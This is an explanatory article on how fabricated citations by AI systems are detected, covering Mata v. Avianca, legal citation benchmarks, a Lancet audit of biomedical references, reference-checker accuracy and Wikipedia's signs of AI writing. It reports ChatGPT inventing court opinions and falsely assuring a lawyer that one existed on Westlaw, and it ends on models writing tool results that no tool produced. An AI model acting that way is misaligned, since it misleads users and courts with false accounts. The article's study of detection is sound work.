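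Existing tools may also be better at confirming valid references than at identifying problematic ones. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) tested five checkers on 104 references, 33 of them problematic. Based on the paper's counts, a warning was only about 1.0 to 2.2 times as likely for a problematic reference as for a valid one, depending on the tool. A pass from RefChecker, one of the five, was about 0.06 times as likely for a problematic reference as for a valid one, though this figure rests on the single problematic reference it missed.

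A warning from a quick check can even be evidence that a reference is good. Shi and colleagues tried Mixtral 8x7B, an older open model that took about a fifth as long as their own system. When the bad references were ones they had altered or invented for the test, Mixtral flagged them about 2.6 times as often as good ones. On references from real manuscripts, it flagged 20% of the bad ones and 26% of the good ones, a ratio of about 0.8. Checking only the manuscript references it flagged would have found fewer bad ones than checking the same number at random.

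## Invented court opinions with real docket numbers

A US court opinion often carries identifiers from several organisations, so a fabricated opinion can contain several wrong identifiers. In his June 2023 sanctions order in *Mata v. Avianca, Inc.*, Judge P. Kevin Castel traced seven identifiers on three opinions that ChatGPT had invented. All seven led to real cases unrelated to the opinions.

### How American courts number their opinions

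A court gives each lawsuit a docket number when someone files it. In the docket number of *Mata* itself, 22-cv-1461 (PKC), "22" is the year, "cv" means civil, and "PKC" is Castel's initials. Appeals courts use a shorter form, such as 18-13694. Courts number cases roughly in the order they arrive, so a made-up docket number, like a made-up PMID, will often match a real record.

A reporter citation shows where an opinion appears in a series of printed volumes called a reporter. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, explain the parts using *Aves v. Shah*, 997 F.2d 762, 767 (10th Cir. 1993). The opinion starts on page 762 of volume 997 of the Federal Reporter's second series, and the federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit issued it in 1993. The number 767 is the pinpoint page, or pincite.

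The commercial databases Westlaw and LexisNexis assign their own numbers, such as 2012 U.S. Dist. LEXIS 17409. An opinion that never appears in a printed volume may have only a docket number and a database number.

### The opinions in Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca replied that he had missed the two-year deadline in the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. One of Mata's lawyers, Steven Schwartz, wanted precedents showing that an airline's bankruptcy suspends that deadline. His firm's research service had limited access to federal cases, so he asked ChatGPT, which he assumed was "like a super search engine".

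Schwartz's colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing that cited the cases ChatGPT had supplied, and the firm submitted it on 1 March 2023. Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases. Castel could not find several of them either, and ordered LoDuca to produce copies of nine. On 25 April LoDuca filed what he presented as copies or excerpts of eight cases, six of which ChatGPT had invented.

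Castel examined in detail the three that claimed to come from federal courts.

| Invented opinion | Identifier as printed | Real case it led to |
|---|---|---|
| *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines* (11th Cir. 2019) | Docket 18-13694 | *Cornea v. U.S. Attorney General* |
| | 925 F.3d 1339 | *J.D. v. Azar*, 925 F.3d 1291 (D.C. Cir. 2019) |
| *Miller v. United Airlines* (2d Cir. 1999) | Docket 98-7926 | *Vitale v. First Fidelity* |
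| | 174 F.3d 366 | *Greenleaf v. Garlock*, 174 F.3d 352 (3d Cir. 1999) |
| *Petersen v. Iran Air* (D.D.C. 2012) | Docket 10-0542 | *Cummins-Allison Corp. v. Kappos* |
| | 905 F. Supp. 2d 121 | *United States v. ISS Marine Services*, a 2012 opinion of the same court that starts on that page |
| | 2012 U.S. Dist. LEXIS 17409 | *United States v. Baker* (W.D. Mich. 2012) |

All seven identifiers pass a format check. The three docket numbers and the Lexis number also pass a lookup check, because each belongs to a real case.

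The reporter citations are less convincing. A citation should give the first page of an opinion, but only the one for "Petersen" gives the first page of a real opinion. The page given for "Varghese", 1339, is 48 pages into *J.D. v. Azar*, and the page given for "Miller" is 14 pages into *Greenleaf*. A database that indexes opinions by their first page would probably find nothing at either page. In a test by Liu and colleagues, CourtListener, a free database of US opinions, found the Supreme Court case *Mohawk Industries v. Carpenter* under its first page, 599, but returned an error for page 608 of the same opinion.

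Schwartz testified that he had searched for "Varghese" and couldn't find it. When he read Avianca's complaint about the missing cases, he thought that ChatGPT was finding them somewhere and that they might be unpublished or hard to access. His firm's subscription was so limited that a genuine federal case could easily have been missing too.

A match check catches all three opinions because every identifier belongs to a case with different parties. The three numbers in "Petersen" are also inconsistent with one another. They lead to three separate lawsuits, each before a different judge, and none of those judges is the one named on the opinion.

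A program that compared only the year would have accepted all three reporter citations, and the one for "Petersen" also had the right court. Reporter volumes, like PMIDs, are numbered chronologically, so a plausible number tends to match the right year.

The cases that "Varghese" cites follow the same pattern. Castel listed six that do not exist as cited. He identified the real case at five of those locations, and in all five the cited year matched the real case's year. Two of the six kept a real case's name and volume number but changed the rest of the citation. *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines* is a Supreme Court decision in volume 516 of that court's reports, but ChatGPT put it in volume 516 of the Federal Reporter, with the wrong court and year. It also moved *In re BDC 56 LLC* from volume 330 of the Federal Reporter to volume 330 of the Bankruptcy Reporter.

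The clerk of the Eleventh Circuit searched for the name "Varghese" rather than the numbers, which was probably the most decisive check on the case. No party called Varghese or Vargese had appeared in that court since its electronic filing system began in 2010. Schwartz eventually gave the court his chat history, which allowed something close to a log check. It contained requests such as "show me more cases", each followed by descriptions of invented cases.

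### Signs in the text itself

Castel also described faults that a careful reader could notice without a database, and they vary a good deal in strength.

"Varghese" lists three judges as its Eleventh Circuit panel, but one of them, Patrick Higginbotham, belonged to the Fifth Circuit. Federal judges sometimes sit as visitors on other courts, so this alone would prove little. The opinion's quotation marks are often unpaired, but a bad scan can also cause that.

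The errors in the opinions' content are harder to excuse. "Varghese" starts as a claim by Susan Varghese over a death and becomes a claim by Anish Varghese over being refused a seat by the airline. His bankruptcy switches chapters of the bankruptcy code without explanation. "Miller" applies a treaty on international flights to the crash of a flight from Denver to Colorado Springs, and mentions a 1992 United Airlines bankruptcy of which there is no public record. "Petersen" confuses Washington, D.C., with the state of Washington.

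"Petersen" also cites itself as a precedent, with a pinpoint to page 126. This is perhaps the most telling fault, because an opinion gets its page numbers only when a publisher prints it, so a judge still writing the opinion would have had no page 126 to cite.

"Varghese" and "Miller" both end abruptly. LoDuca stated in his affidavit that the copies might be incomplete because they contained "only what is made available by online database". Real databases do cut long texts, so this sign of fabrication could pass for a retrieval artifact. LoDuca testified that he had understood the excerpts this way, as the best Schwartz could find with the database he had. But he did not name the database in the affidavit, so the court did not know where to look.

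Schwartz later said that the cases had "various indicia of reliability", including their captions, detailed facts, and judges from the correct locations, although at least one judge was from the wrong location. He had also asked ChatGPT whether "Varghese" was real, and it replied that the case existed and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis.

It is unclear how much the details reassured Schwartz. By early May he had read Avianca's brief and failed to find "Varghese" himself, and Castel called it "highly dubious" that he still could not imagine ChatGPT inventing cases. Castel found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith and ordered them and their firm to pay $5,000.

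### An Arizona brief with real judges' initials

In 2025, an Arizona brief cited invented cases whose docket numbers included judges' initials, another detail that made them convincing. Real docket numbers in the U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona can end with such initials. For example, the sanctions order in *Mavy v. Commissioner of Social Security Administration* is numbered "CV-25-00689-PHX-KML (ASB)", where "ASB" stands for Alison S. Bachus, the judge who wrote the order.

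The brief appealed a denial of disability benefits. Cronkite News reported that it cited *Brown v. Colvin*, *Wofford v. Berryhill* and *Hobbs v. Commissioner of Social Security Administration*, each with a case number and the initials of a real judge in the district. None of these cases existed. The defendants' names were also plausible, because Carolyn Colvin and Nancy Berryhill had both run the Social Security Administration. Bachus found that 12 of the 19 cases in the brief were fabricated, misleading or unsupported.

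According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, a contract writer drafted the brief after acknowledging a warning that courts everywhere were cracking down on AI.

Bachus had first asked the lawyer to explain the citations. In her July 2025 order in *Mavy v. Commissioner of Social Security Administration* (2025), she said the explanation should include copies of the cited cases, or real authority for the same points. Asking for copies is sensible, but in *Mata* the copies also came from ChatGPT, so a copy is useful evidence only if the court can get the same text from another source.

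### Five kinds of citation error

Liu and colleagues sorted the errors in filings like these into five kinds, then built LePhantomCite, a benchmark of 1,300 short passages, to test how well AI systems find them. They took 1,000 passages from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers had ChatGPT, and put errors into half of those passages. The other 300 contain a model's summary of what a real case decided, which the team checked by hand against Westlaw.

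They tested several models as agents that could search CourtListener and the web and read opinions before deciding. The table shows the share of each kind of error that two of these agents found: OpenAI's GPT-5, in a harness the team built, and Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, running Opus 4.8.

| Error | Example | GPT-5 | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | 133 S. Ct. 1017 becomes 446 Cal. Rptr. 4th 183 | 100% | 93.5% |
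| Wrong case name | *Cinel v. Connick* becomes *Boone v. Vinson*, with the citation unchanged | 100% | 83.8% |
| Wrong pinpoint | Page 514 becomes page 511 | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| Misquotation | "falls within those carve-outs" becomes "resides within those exclusions" | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Misstated content | "These rules" becomes "Any private policies", in a statement of what a case decided | 83.2% | 66.4% |

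The perfect score on non-existent citations is less impressive than it looks because the team used reporters that do not exist to make sure the citations were false. A program with a list of real reporters could have caught them with a format check. ChatGPT cited a real reporter for "Varghese", so the score on wrong case names is a better guide to how GPT-5 would have handled the *Mata* opinions, which also gave a real location under the wrong name.

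GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors, but only 40.8% of the passages it flagged contained one. Claude Code found 62.8% of the errors, and 76.1% of its flags were correct. The benchmark has far more errors than an ordinary brief, so a larger share of flags would probably be false in practice. Newer models may do better.

Searching also takes time. GPT-5 used an average of 15.3 steps per passage, and half the passages had at most two citations. The longest brief the team collected had over 1,000 citations.

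Careful lawyers make some of the same mistakes. By following up GPT-5's warnings, the team found more than ten errors in the original briefs, which were all written before ChatGPT. One brief cited a case as 216 F.3d 659 instead of 276 F.3d 659, and another cited page 67 for a passage on page 68. A failed match check therefore shows that something is wrong with the citation, but a reader still has to search for the case by name before concluding that a model made it up.

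### Fabrication rates across ChatGPT models

The same team measured how often ChatGPT fabricates citations. They tested eight successive free default models with 92 requests for legal documents, based on filings that had got people into trouble. They checked more than 8,000 citations against CourtListener and Westlaw, and counted a citation as fabricated if it matched no real case or led to a case with a different name.

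The rate was around 25% for the earlier GPT-3.5 models and fell to 1.23% for early versions of GPT-4o in mid-2024. It was back up to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, released in late 2025, and the increase from GPT-4o's best version is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001). These figures are lower bounds because the count excluded wrong pinpoint citations, altered quotations and real cases that did not support the argument.

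Documents from newer models also took more work to check because they contained more citations and cited more obscure cases. Other opinions had cited the typical case from GPT-3.5 more than 500 times, compared with as few as 105 times for GPT-4o.

The series stops at GPT-5.1, so it doesn't cover the models people use now. It is still a good reason not to assume that each new model will fabricate less than the last.

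### What closed databases hide

US court opinions are in the public domain, but no free service has all of them. CourtListener's lookup tool compares citations with more than 18 million in its collection, according to Hicks (2026) in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*. The tool failed to find 2,854 (about 10%) of the 27,949 citations in the briefs that Liu and colleagues first collected. Most of the missing citations were Westlaw or Lexis numbers.

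A failed lookup is therefore limited evidence of fabrication. Even if CourtListener found none of the fabricated citations, a lookup would be only about ten times as likely to fail for a fabricated citation as for a genuine one. Suppose 6.57% of a document's citations are fabricated, as with GPT-5.1, and CourtListener misses genuine ones as often as it did in the briefs. A citation it cannot find would then have about a 41% chance of being fabricated, so it would more likely be genuine.

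Some AI checkers flag correct citations as errors when they are not on CourtListener. The test passages included 132 such citations, of which Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9%, GPT-5 flagged 25%, and Claude Code flagged about 11%.

GPT-5 often did better by checking other sources. When CourtListener had no entry for the Westlaw number 2006 WL 644442, GPT-5 found another federal court document that cited the same case under that number. Claude Code tended to search for the case by its content instead. That can confirm that the case exists but doesn't check the number, so a real case with an invented Westlaw number could go undetected.

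Pinpoint citations are the hardest to verify because the page numbers often come from commercial publishers, and free copies of opinions may omit them. Of the opinions that the agents retrieved, 19.9% had no usable text or no page numbers. When only the page numbers are missing, an agent can confirm that a quotation is in the opinion but not which page it is on.

Courts treat pinpoint page numbers as a sign of care. In 2024 an Ohio court warned a lawyer that it would disregard case citations that lacked them. But a model can attach a plausible page number to any citation, so the rule helps only if someone checks the page in a paginated copy.

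Canada has a free database, CanLII, that covers nearly all recent decisions, and a tribunal there has described checking a case as a simple search. But AI checkers can't use CanLII yet because it does not allow automated agents (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*).

### How many cases, and what courts now ask

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps the best-known count in his database, *AI Hallucination Cases*. It generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, so it omits filings that nobody questioned. The database had 486 cases in late 2025. By 23 November 2026 it had 2,334, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

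The number of new cases now seems to be falling. Charlotin recorded 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. He attributes the decline mostly to better models and tools. The latest figures may rise as people report more decisions, but the decline has lasted long enough to cast doubt on Liu and colleagues' view that the problem will not correct itself.

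Identifiers cannot reveal whether a real authority supports the point it is cited for, so a citation that fails in this way can still pass the format, lookup and match checks. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports this problem in 933 of the 2,203 matters (42%) then in the database. It would remain even if fewer cases were invented.

Even before *Mata*, Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure required lawyers in federal court to check their filings. Anyone who signs a filing certifies that, after reasonable inquiry, they believe existing law or a serious argument for changing it supports their position, and Castel ruled that a fake opinion is not existing law.

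Newer rules are more specific. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) quotes a change to one state's court rules that requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited". The State Bar of California has proposed a similar duty for lawyers. Meeting this standard means looking up each authority and checking that the citation matches it. A Texas proposal would also have signers vouch that their quotations and statements of what a case decided are not fabricated, which they could do safely only by reading the opinions.

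## References in research papers and on Wikipedia

Peer reviewers seldom check every reference in a research paper. Most studies of fabricated references therefore use software to compare each reference with catalogues of published work. The software makes mistakes, which can make their counts of fabricated references too high or too low.

### Well-formed references that software could not confirm

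Zhao and colleagues collected their 17,443 references by putting 144 research questions from six subject areas to four models, none of which could search. Each question came in five versions. The plain version asked for a paragraph with five references. Three others each added one condition: a range of publication years, a survey of the field with eight references, or an instruction not to claim access to memorised training documents. The fifth combined all three. The table shows the share of references that a program could confirm.

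| Request | Claude Sonnet | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 38.1% | 23.5% | 6.8% | 9.0% |
| Certain years only | 11.9% | 1.9% | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| Survey of the field | 47.5% | 20.3% | 3.8% | 2.0% |
| No claims about training documents | 34.9% | 17.5% | 4.5% | 7.8% |
| All three conditions | 10.6% | 0.5% | 0.8% | 0.1% |

Restricting the years lowered the share for every model, probably because every range ended in 2025 and recent papers appear least often in training data. These models are older, so the percentages are a poor guide to how current models perform, but some of the same kinds of error appear in papers published in 2026.

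The program looked for each reference in Crossref and in Semantic Scholar, a free index of academic papers, and scored the closest record from 0 to 1:

score = 0.60 × title + 0.20 × authors + 0.15 × year + 0.05 × venue

It accepted references that scored at least 0.85, classed those below 0.60 as fabricated, and left the rest unresolved. A reference with a real title, year and journal but entirely invented authors scores 0.80, so it is left unresolved. A reference whose only error is a year that is off by five scores exactly 0.85 and is accepted.

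The program left between 36% and 61% of each model's references unresolved. Zhao and colleagues checked 100 references by hand, including 35 of the unresolved ones. Of those 35, 16 were fabricated, four were real, and the team could not settle the other 15. The program was right about 31 of the 32 references it had accepted and 29 of the 33 it had marked as fabricated. If all the unresolved references divide the way those 35 did, the models fabricated between 33% and 75% of their references, depending on the model and the request.

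The team describes four patterns among the bad references. In "venue laundering", a model attaches a title to a respected journal or conference that never published it. In "author bricolage", it combines surnames common in the field into a list of authors who never wrote such a paper. In the third pattern, it gives a DOI that has the right form but is invalid, or leaves the DOI out. In the fourth, "title drift", the title closely paraphrases a real one.

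A format check would miss all of these except a missing DOI. Looking up each DOI would catch the invalid ones, but this check can't be done when a reference has no DOI. When the models were told not to claim access to their training documents, Llama's rate of complete DOIs fell by 11.4 percentage points, and the share of unresolved references rose slightly for the other three models. Title drift is the hardest to detect automatically, because a program that allows for small differences in genuine titles may also accept a paraphrase.

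### The Lancet audit

Fabrications should be much rarer in published papers, because authors, reviewers and editors have had a chance to remove them. *Fabricated citations* (Topaz, Roguin and Gupta, 2026), a letter in the medical journal *The Lancet*, reports an audit of 2,471,758 biomedical papers from January 2023 to February 2026 in the open-access part of PubMed Central. The papers contained 125.6 million references, and the audit covered the 97.1 million (77%) that had a PMID.

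The audit software fetched the record for each PMID, compared it with the reference, and flagged any mismatch. Filters then removed flagged references that the software had misread. Next, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, removed those that differed only in presentation, such as one that had shortened a real paper's title to "Depression and anxiety in young adults with ID". Finally, the software searched for the remaining titles in PubMed, Crossref, the open catalogue OpenAlex and Google Scholar. It recorded a reference as a real paper with the wrong identifier if it found the title, and as a fabrication if it found nothing.

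The audit found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers, about one in every 24,000 references checked. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference. The rate rose to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026, about ten times the 2023 rate. The letter also reports a twelvefold increase, from about four per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 51.3 in the last quarter of 2025. These counts seem to be of fabricated references rather than affected papers.

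Leaving out references without a PMID probably made the total too low. Most of these references cited websites, books and reports that PubMed does not index. But a nonexistent article has no PMID either, so the audit could include a reference to one only if the reference carried another article's PMID. The audit therefore probably excluded a larger share of fabricated references than of genuine ones.

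A study led by Zhenyue Zhao, summarised by Badalova and Mayr, used a different method and produced a much higher estimate. The team searched by title for 111 million references from four collections of papers, whether or not they had an identifier. It measured the share of titles that matched nothing and subtracted the share from before language models came into use. For PubMed Central in 2025, it estimated that 0.27% of references were fabricated. The papers in the *Lancet* audit had about 39 checked references each, so the audit's rate for late 2025 works out at about 0.013%, roughly a twentieth of that estimate. The title-based estimate could be too high, because it would also count any other increase in references that are hard to find, such as citations of unindexed reports. The true rate probably lies between the two.

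Three reviewers also assessed 500 entries to test the audit's precision, which is the share of references marked as fabricated that really are. They put it at 91%, so about 360 of the 4,046 may be genuine. The test could not measure recall, the share of all fabricated references that the audit finds, because that requires searching for fabrications among the references that passed. If one in 24,000 of those were fabricated, a random sample of 500 would almost certainly contain none, and the reviewers would have had to check hundreds of thousands to find a useful number.

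Topaz and colleagues counted a reference as fabricated only if its title matched no publication, so their count would exclude a reference with a real title and invented authors.

The audit also could not establish who or what had made up the references. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes a paper on a type of bladder surgery in which 18 of the 30 references checked were fabricated. All 18 fitted the paper's narrow subject and named real urologists as authors. It also describes 11 papers in one surgical journal that shared two core authors and together contained 15 fabricated references. This pattern is typical of paper mills, which are businesses that sell manuscripts. The sharpest increase in fabricated references began in mid-2024, about when papers written with the help of chatbots would have started to appear, but paper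 mills may also have become busier.

Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers by the time of the audit, according to an announcement by the University of Eastern Finland, which took part in the audit.

### How reference checkers go wrong

A reference-checking program extracts the title, authors and other details of each reference from a document, looks for a matching record in a database, and compares the two. A genuine reference can look fabricated if the program misreads the page, for example by running the title into the name of the journal. The same can happen if the source isn't in the databases the program searches, or if the database record is wrong.

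The next table gives the results for each of the five free checkers that Badalova and Mayr tested. The references came from three documents.

| Checker | Problematic references flagged (of 33) | Valid references flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

HalRef flagged about three quarters of both groups, so its warnings didn't distinguish between them in these documents. Extraction may be part of the reason, because HalRef expects the two-column layout used by one family of computational linguistics conferences. HalluCiteChecker searches only three databases, which mostly cover computing and related fields, so it would have trouble finding a genuine medical reference. Badalova and Mayr list extraction and coverage among the tools' common problems but don't say how many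 false alarms each caused. One document contained 26 of the 33 problematic references, so the tools' ranking might change with other papers.

*CiteAudit*, the benchmark by Shi and colleagues, is much larger and has two test sets. The generated set has 3,586 genuine references from official bibliographic files and 2,500 with errors that the team introduced. The manuscript set has 2,889 genuine references and 467 bad ones from real papers. In the next table, a false alarm is a genuine reference that the system flagged.

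| System | Bad references caught, generated | False alarms, generated | Bad references caught, manuscripts | False alarms, manuscripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues' checker | 97.1% | 3.8% | 95.1% | 5.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.4% | 0% | 78.4% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75.2% | 14.2% | 75.2% | 14.3% |
| GPTZero | 72.4% | 17.4% | 72.4% | 47.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.0% | 93.8% | 74.7% | 26.2% |

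GPT-5.2 had no false alarms on the generated set but flagged 1,379 of the 2,889 genuine references from manuscripts. The most likely explanation is that people write references untidily, leaving out details or using odd abbreviations, whereas official files are clean. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the opposite, flagging nearly everything in the generated set, which untidiness can't explain. Shi and colleagues found that general-purpose chatbots did not reliably search even when told to, so some verdicts may have come from memory.

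GPTZero, a commercial detector, caught 72.4% of the bad references in both sets. Shi and colleagues take this as evidence that their artificial errors resemble real ones, but the comparison covers only the bad references. GPTZero's false alarm rate rose from 17% to 47% between the sets, so their genuine references evidently differ considerably. A checker that does well on clean references could still be unusable on a real manuscript.

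Even the best checker in the table would produce mostly false alarms on ordinary papers. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* gives a fabrication rate of 0.144%, or about 14 in 10,000 references. If Shi and colleagues' checker performed as it did on manuscripts, it would catch nearly all of those 14 and wrongly flag about 515 of the genuine references.

### Which details give a reference away

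Invented authors are often the clearest sign of a fabricated reference. In *Hallucination Detector*, Neralla, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested a checker on 100 fabricated references that GPTZero had found in papers accepted at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. Three to five reviewers had missed each one. The checker rated 66 "likely hallucinated" and 28 "partial", and wrongly verified six.

Many of the fabricated titles closely resembled real ones. References rated "partial" averaged 93.6 out of 100 for title similarity to the nearest real paper, but only 8.1 for author similarity. Journal similarity was little help in detecting fabrications, since it averaged lower among the six verified fabrications than among those the checker caught.

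The checker nevertheless gives the title the most weight:

score = 0.60 × title + 0.25 × authors + 0.15 × journal

The program marks a reference as verified if it scores 80 or above and as "likely hallucinated" if it scores below 60. A real title alone earns 60 points, so a reference with one can never receive the worst rating, even if everything else is invented. If the program fails to extract the authors, it uses the title score in place of the author score. A reference with a real title, unreadable authors and the wrong journal would then score 85 and pass. The program extracted authors from only 78 of the 100 references. Because it uses a language model to extract them, the same reference can get different ratings on different runs.

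The test contained no genuine references, so it can't show how often the checker raises false alarms. It also used only fabrications that GPTZero had already caught, which may be easier to detect than the ones it missed.

General chatbots can find simple fabrications too. In a pilot, Ali and Elawady took 100 references from student dissertations and planted 20 bad ones, ten nonexistent and ten with altered details. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged all ten nonexistent references, and Gemini Flash 3.5 flagged nine, missing one whose title was close to a real publication's. Claude also caught several of the altered ones. With only ten of each kind, the difference between the two chatbots means little, and Ali and Elawady don't report how many genuine references the chatbots flagged.

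### False alarms from faulty catalogues

Errors in references are much older than chatbots. About one in four references in medical journal articles contains an error, according to the *Lancet* letter quoted by CIDRAP. A failed match check can come from an ordinary mistake or from a fault in the catalogue.

Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027), in *Testing Our Foundations*, separated these causes by hand in computing education research. Of 113,588 references from 5,225 papers published since 2021, they matched 39,620 to records in the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) digital library. A program flagged 1,278 of these because the listed authors differed from those in the library's records. After removing cases where the program had matched the wrong work, the team examined 828.

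The most common problem was in the library's data. In 229 cases (28%), the published paper contained a correct reference, but the library's copy of the reference list had altered it, for example by dropping "et al." from the authors. Special characters caused some of the errors. In one record, the surname "Chesñevar" had become "Ches nevar". An inspector who saw only the library's copy would have wrongly blamed the researchers for these errors.

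Another 188 references were acceptable variations, and 150 cited committee reports, which people refer to in many ways. Another 36 had typing errors or unusual substitutes for "et al.". The remaining 225 had serious errors in the list of authors, most often missing names. One reference left out two of a paper's six authors from the middle of the list, which looks more like carelessness than invention.

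The team looked for fabrications among these 225 references and another 239 whose titles they could not find. They classified a reference as fabricated only if repeated searches found no valid record and some of its details were demonstrably false. Only 30 of the 464 met that standard, and they came from 14 papers, all published in 2025 or 2026. At the field's main conference, the number of fabricated references rose from three in 2025 to 17 in 2026, when 2.3% of papers had at least one.

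These figures are a lower bound. Of the 73,968 references that did not match the library, the team followed up only the 904 that appeared to cite a computing education venue.

Thirteen of the 30 fabrications described papers that did not exist. The other 17 had real titles with at least some invented authors, and the *Lancet* audit's definition would have excluded them. One gave the correct title, conference and DOI of a paper on AI code generation, but named three prominent researchers who had not written it. This reference would pass both a lookup check and a match check that compared only titles. Another had a real title, four false authors and a page range starting at 974, although no paper in that volume starts on that page.

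### Invalid ISBNs and misdirected DOIs on Wikipedia

Wikipedia lets almost anyone add a reference, and its volunteer editors have compiled a list of warning signs called "Signs of AI writing". The list is an advice page rather than a formal policy, and most of its entries concern style, but its section on citations covers several of the same artifacts as the studies of research papers.

Wikipedia's citation templates automatically test an ISBN's check digit and display a warning if it fails. The guide treats a failure as a sign that the number is very likely wrong, which is a weaker claim than that a model invented it. Some invented ISBNs can be spotted without the calculation. A draft from May 2025 cites a book with the ISBN 979-8-987654321-0, which has 14 digits instead of 13 and ends with the digits from 9 to 0 in descending order.

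The guide also lists an unresolvable DOI as a possible sign of an invented reference. It describes several broken links in a new article as a strong sign, particularly if the Internet Archive has no copies of the pages. A single broken link is much weaker evidence, because web pages disappear and people miscopy addresses.

A working DOI can be just as misleading. In one of the guide's examples, ChatGPT cited two articles from the *Proceedings of the IEEE* in a passage on Ohm's law. Both DOIs worked but led to other articles. One of the citations was dated 1967, more than 30 years after its supposed author had died.

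Misdirected identifiers can also come from human editors. Between 2018 and 2023, a design problem in one of Wikipedia's editing tools led people to accidentally cite PubMed articles with very low PMIDs. In 2020, a list of Disney television films cited PMID 9, an article about rat livers. A match check would correctly reject that citation, but an inspector would be wrong to conclude that a chatbot had written it.

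Page numbers are not conclusive either. The guide warns that models often cite books without them, and gives the example of a reference to a real engineering textbook with a valid ISBN. Another example cites page 12 of a real book by the American politician Barry Goldwater for a statement about Edmund Burke, but a search of the book for "Burke" finds nothing.

### Codes left by chatbots that searched

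When a chatbot searches the web, its software may leave traces in the text or links it returns. Unlike a copyright notice or a PMID, these traces come from the chatbot rather than the source. People who paste the answer into Wikipedia often paste the traces too.

One such trace is "turn0search0", which appears to be ChatGPT's internal label for a search result. The website should have turned it into a link. The Decoder's *Here's how to spot AI writing according to Wikipedia editors* dates these labels to February 2025. Another ChatGPT code contains the word "oaicite" and a number. Wikipedia's *Signs of AI writing* calls exposed citation code like this an unambiguous indicator and notes that every chatbot has its own pattern.

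Links can also contain traces of chatbot use. Websites use tags at the end of an address to record where visitors came from, and ChatGPT may add "utm_source=chatgpt.com" or "utm_source=openai" to the sources it gives. For example, an article on the rugby coach Sam Burgess cited an interview in *The Guardian* with "utm_source=chatgpt.com" still in the link. Microsoft's Copilot and xAI's Grok add their own tags, but Gemini and Claude do so less often, so a missing tag is only weak evidence that nobody used a chatbot.

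These artifacts have changed as chatbots have changed. In December 2023, someone used a chatbot that could not search to add text to a Wikipedia article on computer aids for people with brain injuries. One reference was a PubMed link ending in the number 3, apparently because it was the third source in the chatbot's list. PMID 3 is a real 1975 biochemistry paper unrelated to brain injuries. The contributor turned the link into a full citation without checking it.

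Once chatbots could search, some began to mention the search results in their text. In March 2025, an article about the mountain Studniční hora contained a trace of a failed search. It included a statement that information on the mountain's animals was "limited in the provided search results", followed by a guess about what probably lived there.

By 2026, text pasted from Gemini sometimes contained highlighting tags, apparently left over from a feature for double-checking answers. From about July, when OpenAI released GPT-5.6, chatbots also began adding advice on how to treat a source, for example as religious tradition rather than archaeology. The guide notes that such advice was almost unheard of in AI text before then, so it is much weaker evidence of AI use in an older edit. A program that looked only for the codes of early 2025 would miss both signs.

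### What the codes prove

Codes such as "turn0search0" count against fabrication because they are good evidence that a chatbot searched, and therefore that the source it linked to exists. But they don't show that the chatbot wrote the article, because some editors write the text themselves and use a chatbot only to find sources. The guide recommends checking the edit history, which shows whether the text was there before the link.

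The codes also don't show that the source supports the text, and unsupported text is a much more common problem on Wikipedia than invented sources. *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, a report by the nonprofit Wiki Education, examined articles that an AI detector had flagged and found that only 7% had fake sources. More than two thirds cited real, relevant sources that did not contain the information in the article. A search code in such an article would be genuine, but an editor would still have to read the source to find the error.

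### The speedy-deletion rule

Wikipedia's editors normally discuss an article before deleting it, but administrators can delete some kinds of page without discussion. In August 2025, the English Wikipedia added a rule, G15, that extends this to pages unambiguously written by a language model. The rule relies on a short list of the most objective signs. Vaguer signs, such as inflated language or heavy use of bold type, are not enough on their own, and neither is a high score from an AI detector.

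This caution makes sense because the penalty is severe and the process is quick. Under the rule, a tag like "utm_source=chatgpt.com" should not be enough by itself, since it can't show who wrote the text, and an editor may have used a chatbot only to find the source. That remains true under the stricter policy editors adopted in March 2026, which bans using language models to generate or rewrite articles, except for translation and light editing of one's own writing.

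An editor can also delete a leftover code in seconds without opening the source. The guide advises against treating the signs themselves as the problem, because removing them leaves any false statements in place and harder to find.

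## Tool results that no tool produced

The search codes that people paste into Wikipedia come from chatbots that actually searched. But a model can write a search result, a database reply or a program's output when no tool has run. These fabrications are hard to check because a temperature reading or a bank balance has no identifier to look up in a public registry.

### The steps of a tool call

Suppose someone asks an assistant for the temperature in London. A tool call then goes through five steps:

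1. The harness gives the model the question and a list of the available tools.
2. The model writes a request, for example for a tool called get_weather with the city set to London.
3. The harness recognises the request and stops the model from writing any more.
4. The harness runs the tool, which returns, say, 14 degrees and light rain.
5. The harness adds this result to the model's input and restarts the model, which writes the answer.

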